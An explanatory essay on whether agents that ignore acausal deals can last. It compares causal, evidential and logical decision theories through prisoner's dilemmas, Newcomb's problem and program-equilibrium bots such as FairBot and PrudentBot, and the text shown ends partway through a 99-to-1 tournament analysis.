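# Can agents that ignore acausal deals last, and would other agents retaliate against them?

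## What does it mean to ignore acausal deals?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it wants and believes. On the standard academic account, causal decision theory (CDT), the agent takes the option with the best expected effects. In an acausal deal, each party does its part because it expects, by prediction or similar reasoning, that the other will do the same, and the two need never exchange a signal. CDT agents ignore these deals because one party's choice doesn't cause the other's. Whether they can still compete with agents that don't ignore the deals, and whether those agents would have reason to punish them, are questions about games. A very small game is enough to show most of the issues.

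### A game against a near-copy

Suppose a program and a near-copy of it are in separate rooms, with almost the same information. They cannot communicate and will never meet again. Each must choose once and wants points only for itself.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell is the payoff to the program choosing the row. This game is a prisoner's dilemma, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry defines by the order of a player's payoffs. From best to worst, the outcomes are defecting alone (3 here), joint cooperation (2), joint defection (1) and cooperating alone (0).

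A CDT agent assigns some probability q to the near-copy cooperating. Cooperating then gets it 2q on average, while defecting gets it 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Defecting is better by 1 whatever q is, so the agent defects. The near-copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have gotten 2. Even if the CDT agent is quite sure that the near-copy will match its choice, it uses the same q for both options, because nothing it does now can affect the near-copy's choice.

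Evidential decision theory (EDT) drops that last step. An EDT agent judges each move by the outcome it would expect if it learned that it had made that move, and its own move is evidence about the copy's move. If p is the probability that the two make the same choice, cooperation has an expected payoff of 2p, and defection has an expected payoff of p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p. Cooperation therefore has the higher expected payoff when p is greater than three quarters.

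The logical decision theories (LDT) are a younger family, whose main members are timeless, updateless and functional decision theory (TDT, UDT, FDT). An LDT agent asks which output of the algorithm it is now running would be best, according to *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an online primer on Arbital. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) spells out the reasoning for an agent facing its exact twin. Both follow the same course of reasoning, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, depending on how that reasoning ends. Mutual cooperation is better for the agent, so the reasoning ends in "cooperate".

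The argument weakens gradually as the other agent becomes a less exact copy. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers two agents whose decisions match 80 per cent of the time. If an FDT agent supposes that its own function outputs "cooperate", it gives the other agent a 0.8 probability of cooperating. On the payoffs above, cooperation is then worth 1.6 and defection 1.4, so the deal goes through. At 70 per cent the two figures swap and the FDT agent defects. An acausal deal therefore requires the parties to resemble each other closely enough for the payoffs involved.

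EDT and LDT agree so far, but they treat another kind of correlation differently. The standard example is the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion gives people a taste for smoking and nearly always gives them cancer. An EDT agent doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The FDT agent treats the lesion as fixed whatever it decides, because the lesion doesn't depend on a computation of anyone's decision, as a twin's choice or a good predictor's forecast does.

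Two choices are logically correlated when they depend on each other because both result from the same or similar computations. Yudkowsky and Soares use pocket calculators to illustrate how this differs from coincidence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, though neither causes the other to do so. If both also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would leave the other pink. From here on, an "ignoring agent" is one that gives logical correlation no weight when it chooses. Agents that follow causal decision theory (CDT) are the standard example.

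The LDT account is incomplete. To weigh its options, an FDT agent must consider what would happen if its decision function gave an output that, as a matter of logic, it does not give. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how to do this, and they call it the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) states that we cannot yet say, even in principle, how FDT agents could find out what they need to know. The problem is easy to miss with exact twins, because their decisions always match. With a near-copy, someone has to estimate how likely the decisions are to match, such as 80 per cent, and there is no agreed method for doing so.

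### Newcomb's problem and the argument from riches

Most of the debate about this has used a different example, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she predicted one-boxing, and has left. CDT agents take both boxes, because the contents are fixed and taking both yields $1,000 more than taking the opaque box alone. EDT and FDT agents take only the opaque box.

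The twin game is very nearly the same as Newcomb's problem, as David Lewis argued in 1979. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's translation, each player's cooperation puts an amount m in the other's opaque box, and a player who defects also takes a visible amount t. With m = 2 and t = 1, this gives exactly the table above. Some philosophers, including Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez, deny that the two puzzles are equivalent. How accurate the predictor must be depends on m and t. With 2 and 1, its predictions must be right more than 75 per cent of the time for one-boxing to have the higher conditional expectation. With a million and a thousand, the threshold is 50.05 per cent.

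One-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?", since one-boxers get millions and two-boxers get thousands. Schwarz notes in *Why ain'cha rich?* that this is the only argument for one-boxing that Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, discusses at any length in his book on the subject.

*Why Ain'cha Rich?* (Lewis, 1981) gives the two-boxers' answer: they never had a choice about the million, because it was already unavailable when they chose. "The riches were reserved for the irrational". James Joyce later wrote a dialogue on this point between Rachel, who takes the extra thousand, and Irene, who refuses it. Rachel admits that she wishes she were the type to refuse, but explains that she envies Irene's options and that she chose correctly given her own.

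Lewis did not think this answer would convert anyone, because two-boxers cannot show that one-boxers face the same problem. Two-boxers would like to say that a predictor could just as easily reward whatever one-boxers call irrational, but that story contradicts itself. If the predictor credibly announced that he would leave a million for whichever choice is irrational according to EDT, the announcement would make that choice good news, and so it would no longer be irrational according to EDT. One-boxers can therefore deny that their kind of rationality could ever be foreseeably penalised in this way, while two-boxers can still say that wealth proves nothing. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, called it a standoff.

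In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells tries to give CDT a better defence. He imagines a case where the opaque box holds the million if and only if an observer judged that the agent has blue eyes, and where blue-eyed people happen to one-box. The blue-eyed people end up richer, but nobody would infer that they chose well, because they gave up $1,000 every time. Comparing people's winnings tells us about their rationality only if they all had the same opportunities. Wells thinks Newcomb's predictor gives people unequal opportunities, as the observer does.

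He then builds a case with equal opportunities, in which a fair coin alone decides whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. The agent can take the box for free or, foolishly, pay $3,000 for it. A predictor controls only a light, which carries some information about the box's contents and the agent's coming choice. An EDT agent foresees that seeing the light would lead it to pay for the box, so it pays $2,000 to avoid looking. It loses $1,000 a round on average, while a CDT agent gains $1,000. This looks like a good argument against EDT, but it probably doesn't apply to the logical theories, since an LDT agent can decide to take the box for free whatever the light shows.

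The two sides disagree most over the analogy with eye colour. One-boxers reply that no decision can change the colour of one's eyes, whereas the predictor is responding to the decision itself, and anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Two-boxers reply that at the moment of choice the prediction is as fixed as eye colour. It's hard to see what further fact would settle this. But nobody disputes the payoffs. Even if Rachel is perfectly rational, Irene will be richer and will outbid her at every auction they both attend. That difference in wealth matters more to which agents last than which of them counts as rational.

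### Policies, and what reading code does

A policy specifies what an agent would do in each situation it might face. Policies matter because other agents can respond to them before those situations arise. The usual example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a traveller is stranded in the desert and the only driver around is selfish and good at spotting lies. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) discusses a version in which the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and he wants $100 on arrival. A CDT traveller wouldn't pay, because he gains nothing by paying once he is safe. The driver can tell, so he leaves the traveller there. An EDT traveller is left behind too, because once he is home, paying would only be evidence that he will be $100 poorer. An FDT traveller would pay, so the driver rescues him.

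The driver is responding to what the traveller would do in a situation that hasn't come up yet. He doesn't care about the traveller's philosophy and bears him no ill will. A policy-sensitive agent also responds to what others would do, and it chooses its own policy knowing that others may predict it in the same way.

An agent that chooses whole policies by their physical effects will still defect against its twin, because its policy does not physically cause the twin's. To cooperate, it must also treat the twin's policy as a logical consequence of its own. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* makes this point with causal diagrams in which an agent's decision rule is a separate variable.

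Most reasoning that involves source code is not acausal. Suppose a CDT agent reads the near-copy's code before moving and learns that the copy will cooperate. The agent now knows that q is 1, so it defects and collects 3. If the code had shown that the copy would defect, q would be 0, and the agent would defect and collect 1. Reading code is an ordinary way of learning about the world, like reading a letter. It changes the CDT agent's estimate of q, but defection is still worth 1 more at every q.

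The situation changes if the agent chooses earlier, by picking a program to play the game for it, and the opposing program will read that program. The choice then causally affects the opponent's move, so a CDT agent has a reason to send a program that cooperates on suitable conditions. The philosopher Peter Danielson wrote programs of roughly this kind, which cooperate with their own copies and defect against unconditional defectors. Game theorists use the term "program equilibrium" for stable outcomes between such programs, and the players don't need any unusual beliefs about logic to reach them.

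Reputation works similarly. Yudkowsky points out that a CDT agent will take one box today if the predictor bases her next forecast on today's behaviour and the future millions outweigh the lost $1,000. The agent loses this motive if the predictor can forecast agents' choices equally well whatever their record. Acausal reasoning begins only in that case, where the agent's present choice cannot physically affect the other's move but the agent still takes the connection between them into account, either as evidence (EDT) or as something its own output determines (LDT).

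An agent that ignores acausal deals can still read code, sign contracts, protect its reputation and punish cheaters. It misses only the gains that depend on a link between choices that its present actions can't influence.

### Three ways to last

Saying that such an agent can be "sustained" might mean that it earns as much as the agents around it, that it keeps its share of the population when agents with higher payoffs multiply faster, or that it would not choose to rewrite its own decision procedure (reflective stability). An agent can have one of these properties without the others.

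Suppose CDT and FDT agents meet at random, play the game above once with each partner, and can always tell which kind they face. Two FDT agents with the same decision function cooperate, but *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* observes that an FDT agent stops cooperating against a CDT agent. If a fraction x of the population follows FDT, an FDT agent averages 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x, while a CDT agent averages 1. The CDT agents' share of the population shrinks because FDT agents earn more, even though the CDT agents' own payoff never falls. If a few CDT agents instead join a population of naive agents who cooperate with everyone, they start out earning nearly 3. They always earn exactly 1 more than the cooperators, so they take over, but by the end they mostly meet each other and their payoff has fallen to about 1.

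Reflective stability depends even less on how well an agent does. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that always takes whichever option comes first in the alphabet. It does badly almost everywhere, but it will never switch to another decision theory, because none comes before "alphabetical". Any agent that values its own procedure for its own sake is stable in the same trivial way. A CDT agent, by contrast, can be unstable even while it is earning as much as any other agent. If it expects to meet good predictors, it has a causal reason to modify itself beforehand, and the procedure it would adopt is called Son-of-CDT.

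### Withholding, exploitation and punishment

"Retaliation" also covers several things. One is withholding, which means refusing to cooperate, as the FDT agents in the mixed population do. This requires no wish to punish, because defecting against a sure defector earns 1 and cooperating earns 0.

Exploitation means demanding most of the gains from an agent that will settle for little. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or gets nothing. On the textbook analysis, which Arbital traces to CDT, a responder in a one-off game should accept $1, so a proposer who knows this offers $1. The proposer gains $9 from the deal itself, which distinguishes exploitation from retaliation meant to teach a lesson.

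Costly punishment means accepting a loss in order to harm someone else, such as giving up one point to take two from them. It leaves the punisher worse off than walking away would have, so the punisher needs some other reason to do it, the most obvious being its effect on agents who anticipated it. An agent that ignores acausal deals can expect withholding and exploitation from any selfish, well-informed agent, but joint retaliation in the full sense means costly punishment, which is much harder to explain.

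Hostile treatment also varies in what triggers it, which gives the dispute over riches practical relevance. Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a decision problem fair when the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the dilemma at hand. Behaviour includes what the agent would do, but not which algorithm leads it to do so. Newcomb's problem is fair by this test because the predictor rewards anyone who will take one box, for whatever reason. (Nozick's original version was, strictly speaking, unfair. In a footnote, he had the predictor leave the box empty for anyone she expected to decide by tossing a coin, and Yudkowsky objects that this penalises a method of choosing.) The problem would be unfair if the predictor scanned brains and emptied the box for everyone who follows CDT, whatever they would choose.

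The boundary is not entirely sharp. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes any agent that acts as a stored copy of a particular FDT agent would. The rule is defined only in terms of behaviour, but that FDT agent can never win, and they admit they don't know a principled way to rule out such cases.

Agents who withhold cooperation from those they predict will defect pose a fair problem, because a CDT agent that had bound itself beforehand to cooperate would be unharmed. Agents who search for CDT agents and punish them all pose an unfair one, because even the bound agent is punished. CDT agents that could detect FDT in the same way could punish its followers too. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no decision theory is safe from such punishment, and that losing to it is little evidence about which theory is better for making decisions, but it could still wipe out the agents it targets.

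## Can agents that read each other's source code cooperate without acausal reasoning?

In a program game, each player writes a program to play on their behalf. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs a move, and the players make no further choices. An agent that ignores acausal deals can take part on equal terms, but how well it does depends on which programs it plays against and on whether it wrote its program or is the program.

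### Cooperating only with a copy

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz gave these games their standard form in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). The paper starts from John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Its example is a prisoner's dilemma between two programmers who must each decide whether to let the public use some of their disk space.

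Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 2 on the payoffs used here. If one player submits a different text instead, even one that differs by a single character, the other player's program defects. The player who switched then gets 1 if the new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Both are worse than 2, so neither player has a reason to switch.

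No program can get the payoff of 3 against a copy-matching program, because a copy-matching program cooperates only with copies of itself, which cooperate back. Tennenholtz calls a pair like this a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program while the other's stays the same. It is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in which the players choose programs rather than moves. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 had described the same program before Tennenholtz named the equilibrium, according to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022).

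### The folk theorem and the punishment inside it

Tennenholtz then shows that programs can stabilise many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. His result is a folk theorem, meaning a result that almost any outcome can be stable if players who deviate can expect punishment. Earlier folk theorems were about games that the same players repeat many times, but his applies to games played only once.

The theorem uses each player's minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the other player can hold them to when they respond as well as they can. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the first player can get at most 3 if the second cooperates and at most 1 if the second defects, so the first player's minimax payoff is 1.

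By the folk theorem, a pair of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can produce it with some pair of strategies, which may involve independent randomising, and each player gets at least their minimax payoff. The "only if" half is easy to prove for two players, since each can always submit a program that guarantees them their minimax payoff.

To prove the other half, Tennenholtz writes a longer copy-matching program. It stores each player's part in the target outcome and the harshest strategy against each player. If the texts match, it plays its part; otherwise, it plays the harshest strategy against the other player. A player who deviates therefore gets at most their minimax payoff, which is no more than they would have gotten by submitting the same program.

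All of the stability comes from this punishment. When both players submit the program, neither copy carries the punishment out, so including it doesn't lower their payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma the punishment is also very mild, since it only means defecting against a program that may well be defecting already. The punisher withholds cooperation rather than accepting a lower payoff to hurt the other player.

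In other games, a program equilibrium can be much worse for one player. Suppose we add a third move, "wreck", which leaves both players with 0 whatever the other does. Each player's minimax payoff falls from 1 to 0. There is now a program equilibrium in which the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates only 20 per cent of the time, so the first averages 0.4 and the second 2.8. The first player would be better off if both defected. But a player who submits any program other than the prescribed one gets wrecked, so the first player would get 0 by deviating, which is worse than 0.4. Carrying out this threat against a defector would leave the second player with 0, when defecting would have earned 1. That loss doesn't affect the theorem, which requires only that no player can gain by deviating alone. If nobody deviates, the threat is never carried out.

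### Why matching copies is brittle

Two people who want to cooperate by this method must submit exactly the same text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change to one copy, such as an extra comment, makes the two programs defect against each other. Versions written in different programming languages cannot cooperate either. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compare a population of these programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

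A programmer could add a list of approved texts, but someone would have to choose them in advance, and the program would still defect against any cooperative program left off the list. Daniel Filan pointed out in episode *49* of his podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld, that crude text checks have some value when a program has little time to analyse its opponent. Still, responding to what the other program does, however it is written, would be much better.

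### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program named FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Source code can be encoded as a number, so arithmetic can express and prove facts about what programs do.

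FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that arithmetic proves only true statements. The outcome is much less obvious when FairBot meets another FairBot, because each searches for a proof about the other, whose move depends on a proof about the first, and so on without end. One might guess that neither search succeeds and both defect.

In fact both cooperate. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns claims of the form "if S is provable, then S is true". One might expect arithmetic to prove every claim of this form, since arithmetic is supposed to prove only truths. Löb showed that it proves such a claim only when it can prove S itself. This sounds like a limitation, but it also provides a way to show that S is provable: show that arithmetic proves the conditional claim, and S follows. For two FairBots, the argument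 runs like this:

1. Let S be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If a proof of S existed, each FairBot's search would find a proof that the other cooperates, and so each would cooperate. S would then be true.
3. Step 2 relies only on the text of the two programs, so arithmetic can prove it. Arithmetic therefore proves "if S is provable, then S".
4. By Löb's theorem, arithmetic proves S. The proof exists, both searches find it, and both programs cooperate.

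Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result, in an unpublished draft. The argument doesn't depend on the two programs having the same text, so it also covers FairBots written in different programming languages, and even some that search for proofs in different formal systems.

Programs like FairBot reach whichever outcome they try to prove, so the direction of the rule matters. Suppose a program defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though it seems friendlier than FairBot because it cooperates by default. The proof uses the same four steps, with S as "both defect".

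FairBot's one defect, from a selfish player's point of view, is that it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have gotten 3. Barasz and colleagues answer the worry that exploiting such an opponent is unkind by comparing it to a cold virus. The virus could have mutated to make its host much sicker and didn't, so in a sense it has "cooperated", but nobody thinks the host should repay it by going out and infecting friends. Their improved program, PrudentBot, requires proof that the opponent cooperates with it, as FairBot does, but also requires proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

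For its second search, PrudentBot adds an axiom stating that arithmetic is consistent. It needs this axiom to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, because that proof must show that FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing this requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, which arithmetic can't prove about itself by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

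As described, FairBot may search forever. A real program has to stop, for instance after checking all proofs up to some length k. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, credits Andrew Critch with the version that halts, in which two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Levine lists finding an explicit threshold for k as an open problem. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since formalized the theory of these bounded programs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. This makes an undetected mistake in the theory much less likely, but it doesn't shorten the programs' searches.

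### Cooperating on simulation

A simpler way to find out what another program would do is to run it. But if both programs do this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and so on, so neither finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a little randomness. With some small probability ε, its program, which later literature calls the grounded FairBot, cooperates without running the opponent's program. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against its own and copies the result.

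Suppose ε is 0.1 and two grounded FairBots meet. The first has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating outright. Otherwise it simulates the second, which has the same chance of cooperating outright and otherwise simulates the first, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Each program copies the move of the one it simulated, so the cooperation passes back up the chain. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and each gets 2. The chain contains ten runs on average.

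Now suppose the opponent is some other program that cooperates with probability p against the grounded FairBot. The simulated run and the real one receive the same input, so p is the same in both. The grounded FairBot cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.9p. The opponent gains 2 whenever the grounded FairBot cooperates and gains 1 whenever it defects itself, so on average it gets:

2(0.1 + 0.9p) + (1 − p) = 1.2 + 0.8p

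An opponent that always defects gets 1.2, one that cooperates half the time gets 1.6, and one that always cooperates gets 2, so full cooperation is the best reply. For any ε, the opponent's payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p, so cooperation is the best reply as long as ε is less than one half. Because of its randomness, the grounded FairBot cooperates with DefectBot a tenth of the time and averages 0.9 against it, slightly less than the 1 it would get by always defecting. Cutting ε to 0.01 raises this average to 0.99 but lengthens the average chain of simulations from 10 runs to 100.

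Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. The simulations correspond to earlier rounds. The original program responds to only one earlier round, so it can't use strategies that depend on a longer history, and it doesn't extend well to games with three or more players. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) presents a version that draws a random number of past rounds, simulates all the programs in each of them, and responds to the whole history. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can achieve in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player more than their minimax payoff, which is nearly all of Tennenholtz's folk theorem. Cooper and colleagues also prove that simulation can't recover the full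 theorem without shared randomness.

They prefer simulation to proof partly for practical reasons. It may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, but one can always run it. However, simulation takes computing time, and in the generalised version the number of simulations can grow so fast that the expected running time is infinite, even though the programs halt with probability 1. Most of those simulations are duplicates, so storing the results saves time.

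Agents using the two approaches can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot, the grounded FairBot and a PrudentBot slightly modified to accept an opponent that defects against DefectBot most of the time all cooperate with one another. The copy-matcher cooperates with none of them. Players who want to cooperate therefore no longer need to agree on the text of a program, or even on a method.

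### The designer and the program

The table shows what each program earns against several opponents on the payoffs used here, with ε at 0.1 for the grounded FairBot.

| Program submitted | Against its own copy | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Against CooperateBot | Against DefectBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DefectBot | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Copy-matcher | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
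| FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Grounded FairBot | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |

Suppose a designer who follows CDT must choose a row. She thinks the opposing program is FairBot or PrudentBot with probability r, and otherwise DefectBot. If she submits DefectBot, she gets 1 for certain. If she submits FairBot, her expected payoff is 2r + (1 − r) = 1 + r, which is better for any r above zero. If she also thinks she might meet CooperateBot, she should submit PrudentBot, which does at least as well as DefectBot in every column.

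Her reasoning is entirely causal, because the opposing program reads the text she submits. She doesn't need to believe that her choice affects which program the other designer submitted, or that the two designers think alike.

The submitted program could also be a CDT agent that receives FairBot's code and then chooses a move. FairBot's move depends on the CDT program's code, which is already fixed, so the CDT program defects, just as a CDT agent does against its near-copy. Because the CDT program won't cooperate, FairBot finds no proof that it will, and defects too. The CDT program gets 1, while a program that cooperated with FairBot would have gotten 2. The CDT program's row in the table is the same as DefectBot's. It may see that FairBot would have cooperated with a different program, but it can't change its own code by the time it chooses.

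There is an exception when the opponent is the grounded FairBot, which runs the CDT program to see what it does. The program receives the same input in a simulation as in the real game, so it can't tell which it is in. If it takes seriously the possibility that it is being simulated, it has a causal reason to cooperate, because a simulated run's output determines the opponent's real move. With ε at 0.1, there is one real run and an average of 0.9 simulated runs, so the program might assign a probability of 0.9/1.9, or about 47 per cent, to being simulated. Cooperating loses 1 in the real run and gains 2 in a simulated one, so the expected gain of about 0.95 exceeds the expected loss of about 0.53. This assumes that a simulated run counts the real game's payoff as its own, and that counting runs is the right way to get the probability, neither of which is obvious. The argument also doesn't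 apply to FairBot or PrudentBot, which look for proofs about the CDT program and don't need to run it.

The contrast between designer and program explains much of the disagreement about whether this kind of cooperation supports acausal decision theories. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that it doesn't. A CDT agent can commit to a conditional program, such as a copy-matcher, FairBot or the grounded FairBot. Programs carry out these commitments and read each other by ordinary causal means, so nobody has to follow an acausal theory. DiGiovanni is replying to claims like Arbital's that a pure CDT agent will dismiss the argument for cooperating with FairBot, because nothing it does now can change what FairBot has already played. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem* also concludes that CDT can't adequately describe how algorithms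 compete when they reason about each other's code.

DiGiovanni's argument fully succeeds for the designer, who needs a conditional program and a reason to submit it, because CDT provides the reason. But DiGiovanni concedes that a program running CDT at the moment of play will defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where it can only choose "cooperate" or "defect". So DiGiovanni is right about an agent that can still choose the code FairBot will read, but Arbital is right once the agent's code is fixed and it is facing FairBot.

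An agent that already exists but can still bind itself can get 2 if it adopts a conditional commitment before others read its code and they can see the commitment when they do. If it learns about the game too late, or can't make the commitment visible, it gets 1. DiGiovanni thinks that many, if not most, real prisoner's dilemmas leave room for such commitments, especially for advanced AI systems. This seems plausible for agents that expect to deal with others and have time to prepare, but he doesn't estimate how often they would have that chance.

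A commenter on the post, interstice, objected that if CDT agents do well only by committing to act like LDT agents, there is pressure towards acausal theories after all. DiGiovanni answered that these commitments help only where they causally affect what others expect. An agent under this pressure would learn to make a good impression on those who can observe it. It would have no reason to make sacrifices, as an LDT agent sometimes does, where no earlier commitment could have influenced anyone. This looks correct as a point about incentives, but it leaves open what a CDT agent would become if it could rewrite itself freely.

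It's also unclear whether the submitted program is free of acausal reasoning. Oesterheld's note describes another program, due to Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. This is very close to how an LDT agent reasons about its twin. A CDT designer could submit this program for purely causal reasons and collect 2 from every FairBot the program met. The designer can therefore prosper here while ignoring logical correlation, but the program playing the game would not be ignoring it. FairBot is harder to classify. It has no preferences and compares no options, so it doesn't follow any decision theory.

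### What the folk theorem leaves open

A program equilibrium guarantees only that neither player can gain by switching programs alone. It doesn't explain how two designers who have never spoken come to submit compatible programs, or why they would settle on a good equilibrium rather than a bad one. Duclaux and colleagues point out that mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the program game, since no program can get more than 1 against DefectBot. In a later comment on his own post, DiGiovanni listed equilibrium among the ideas he would now criticise, calling it "a misleading and ill-motivated frame for game theory".

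FairBot helps considerably in the prisoner's dilemma, because a designer who submits it loses nothing against DefectBot and gains if the opponent is conditional. It doesn't help much with unequal outcomes. On the original payoffs, without the "wreck" move, there is a program equilibrium in which the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates 60 per cent of the time. The first averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. Both do better than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, so the threat to defect is enough to stop either from deviating. The theorem doesn't favour the equal split over this one or its mirror image. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural analogues of FairBot turn other games into coordination or bargaining games and don't show how to resolve those. DiGiovanni likewise distinguishes problems where everyone agrees on the better outcome, which conditional commitments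 solve, from those where each side wants a different one.

Tennenholtz's theorem also doesn't determine which agents get punished. Suppose everyone in a population submits the same copy-matcher, and a newcomer submits FairBot, which cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with it. FairBot's text is different, so the copy-matchers defect, and FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. The residents get 2 from each other, while the newcomer gets 1 from every match, as DefectBot would. If CDT designers wrote the copy-matchers, then agents that ignore acausal deals do well while a policy-sensitive program gets only the payoff for mutual defection. A population of FairBots treats a CDT program the same way, and the theorem allows both outcomes.

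Programs can also be written to punish particular opponents. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with DefectBot. It therefore defects against FairBot and PrudentBot, which get 1, and cooperates with CooperateBot, which gets 2. More generally, a program can reward or punish any feature of another's code. No program is best against every opponent, because for any program one can write an opponent that defects against it alone and cooperates with everything else. Barasz and colleagues think TrollBot is unlikely to arise naturally, though they admit they have no formal argument for this. The theorem shows only that punishing CDT agents can be part of an equilibrium, not whether anybody would have an incentive to submit a program that does so.

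These results also assume that agents know an unusual amount about each other. Barasz and colleagues call the perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their set-up. Even if players can read each other's code perfectly, they may have private information that the code doesn't reveal, such as how much they stand to gain or lose. DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, observe that work on program equilibrium had largely neglected how such information can cause cooperation to fail.

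## What happens when agents that ignore correlation are hard to recognise?

FairBot can refuse to cooperate with a CDT program because it can read that program's code, but most agents can't inspect each other this way. Two agents may meet once, knowing only what kinds of agent are around and in what proportions. An agent that ignores acausal deals can then benefit from other agents' cooperation without cooperating in return. How well it does, and for how long, depends on how common each kind of agent is and how often cooperators can tell the kinds apart.

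### One CDT agent among ninety-nine LDT agents

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), describes a population of mostly TDT and UDT agents, with a few CDT agents. Everyone knows the proportions, but nobody knows who the CDT agents are. The agents are paired at random and play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each TDT or UDT agent cooperates, because its partner is very probably another TDT or UDT agent and it expects such agents to choose as it does. The CDT agents defect and do better. The case appears in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, where Wei Dai lists the problems that this line of work has uncovered and admits to being unsure whether UDT is on the right track.

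Cooperating is still every LDT agent's best choice even if it knows exactly how likely its partner is to follow CDT, so the CDT agents don't have to deceive anyone.

*99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample to LDT doing better than CDT* (Yudkowsky, 2016) turns the case into a tournament in which 99 LDT agents and 1 CDT agent each play every other agent once. With the payoffs used here, the CDT agent gets 3 from each of its 99 cooperating opponents, for a total of 297. Each LDT agent gets 2 from each of the 98 other LDT agents and 0 from the CDT agent, for a total of 196.

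The LDT agents may still have chosen well. Jaime Sevilla Molina, commenting below Yudkowsky's article, points out that an LDT agent gains by cooperating, given its own position. (He credits it with 198 points, overlooking the CDT agent's defection, but this doesn't affect his argument.) If the LDT agents defected, every agent would defect in every match and get 99 points. Cooperating therefore gains each LDT agent 97 points, even though the CDT agent ends up 101 points ahead. Sevilla adds that things change if the only prize is for outscoring the CDT agent. An LDT agent can't win that prize, because it falls behind if it cooperates and only ties if it defects. Evolution is more like this second contest, since an agent's share of the population depends on its payoff relative to other agents' payoffs.

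Yudkowsky gives two answers on behalf of LDT. The first is that the CDT agent's advantage comes from being different from the other agents and has little to do with CDT. Suppose one LDT agent in the tournament ran a slightly different algorithm, which Yudkowsky calls LDT-Prime, and so didn't see its choices as correlated with the others'. It would defect too. LDT-Prime and the CDT agent would each get 295: 3 from each of the 98 remaining LDT agents and 1 from playing each other. LDT-Prime would also get the million in Newcomb's problem, which the CDT agent can't.

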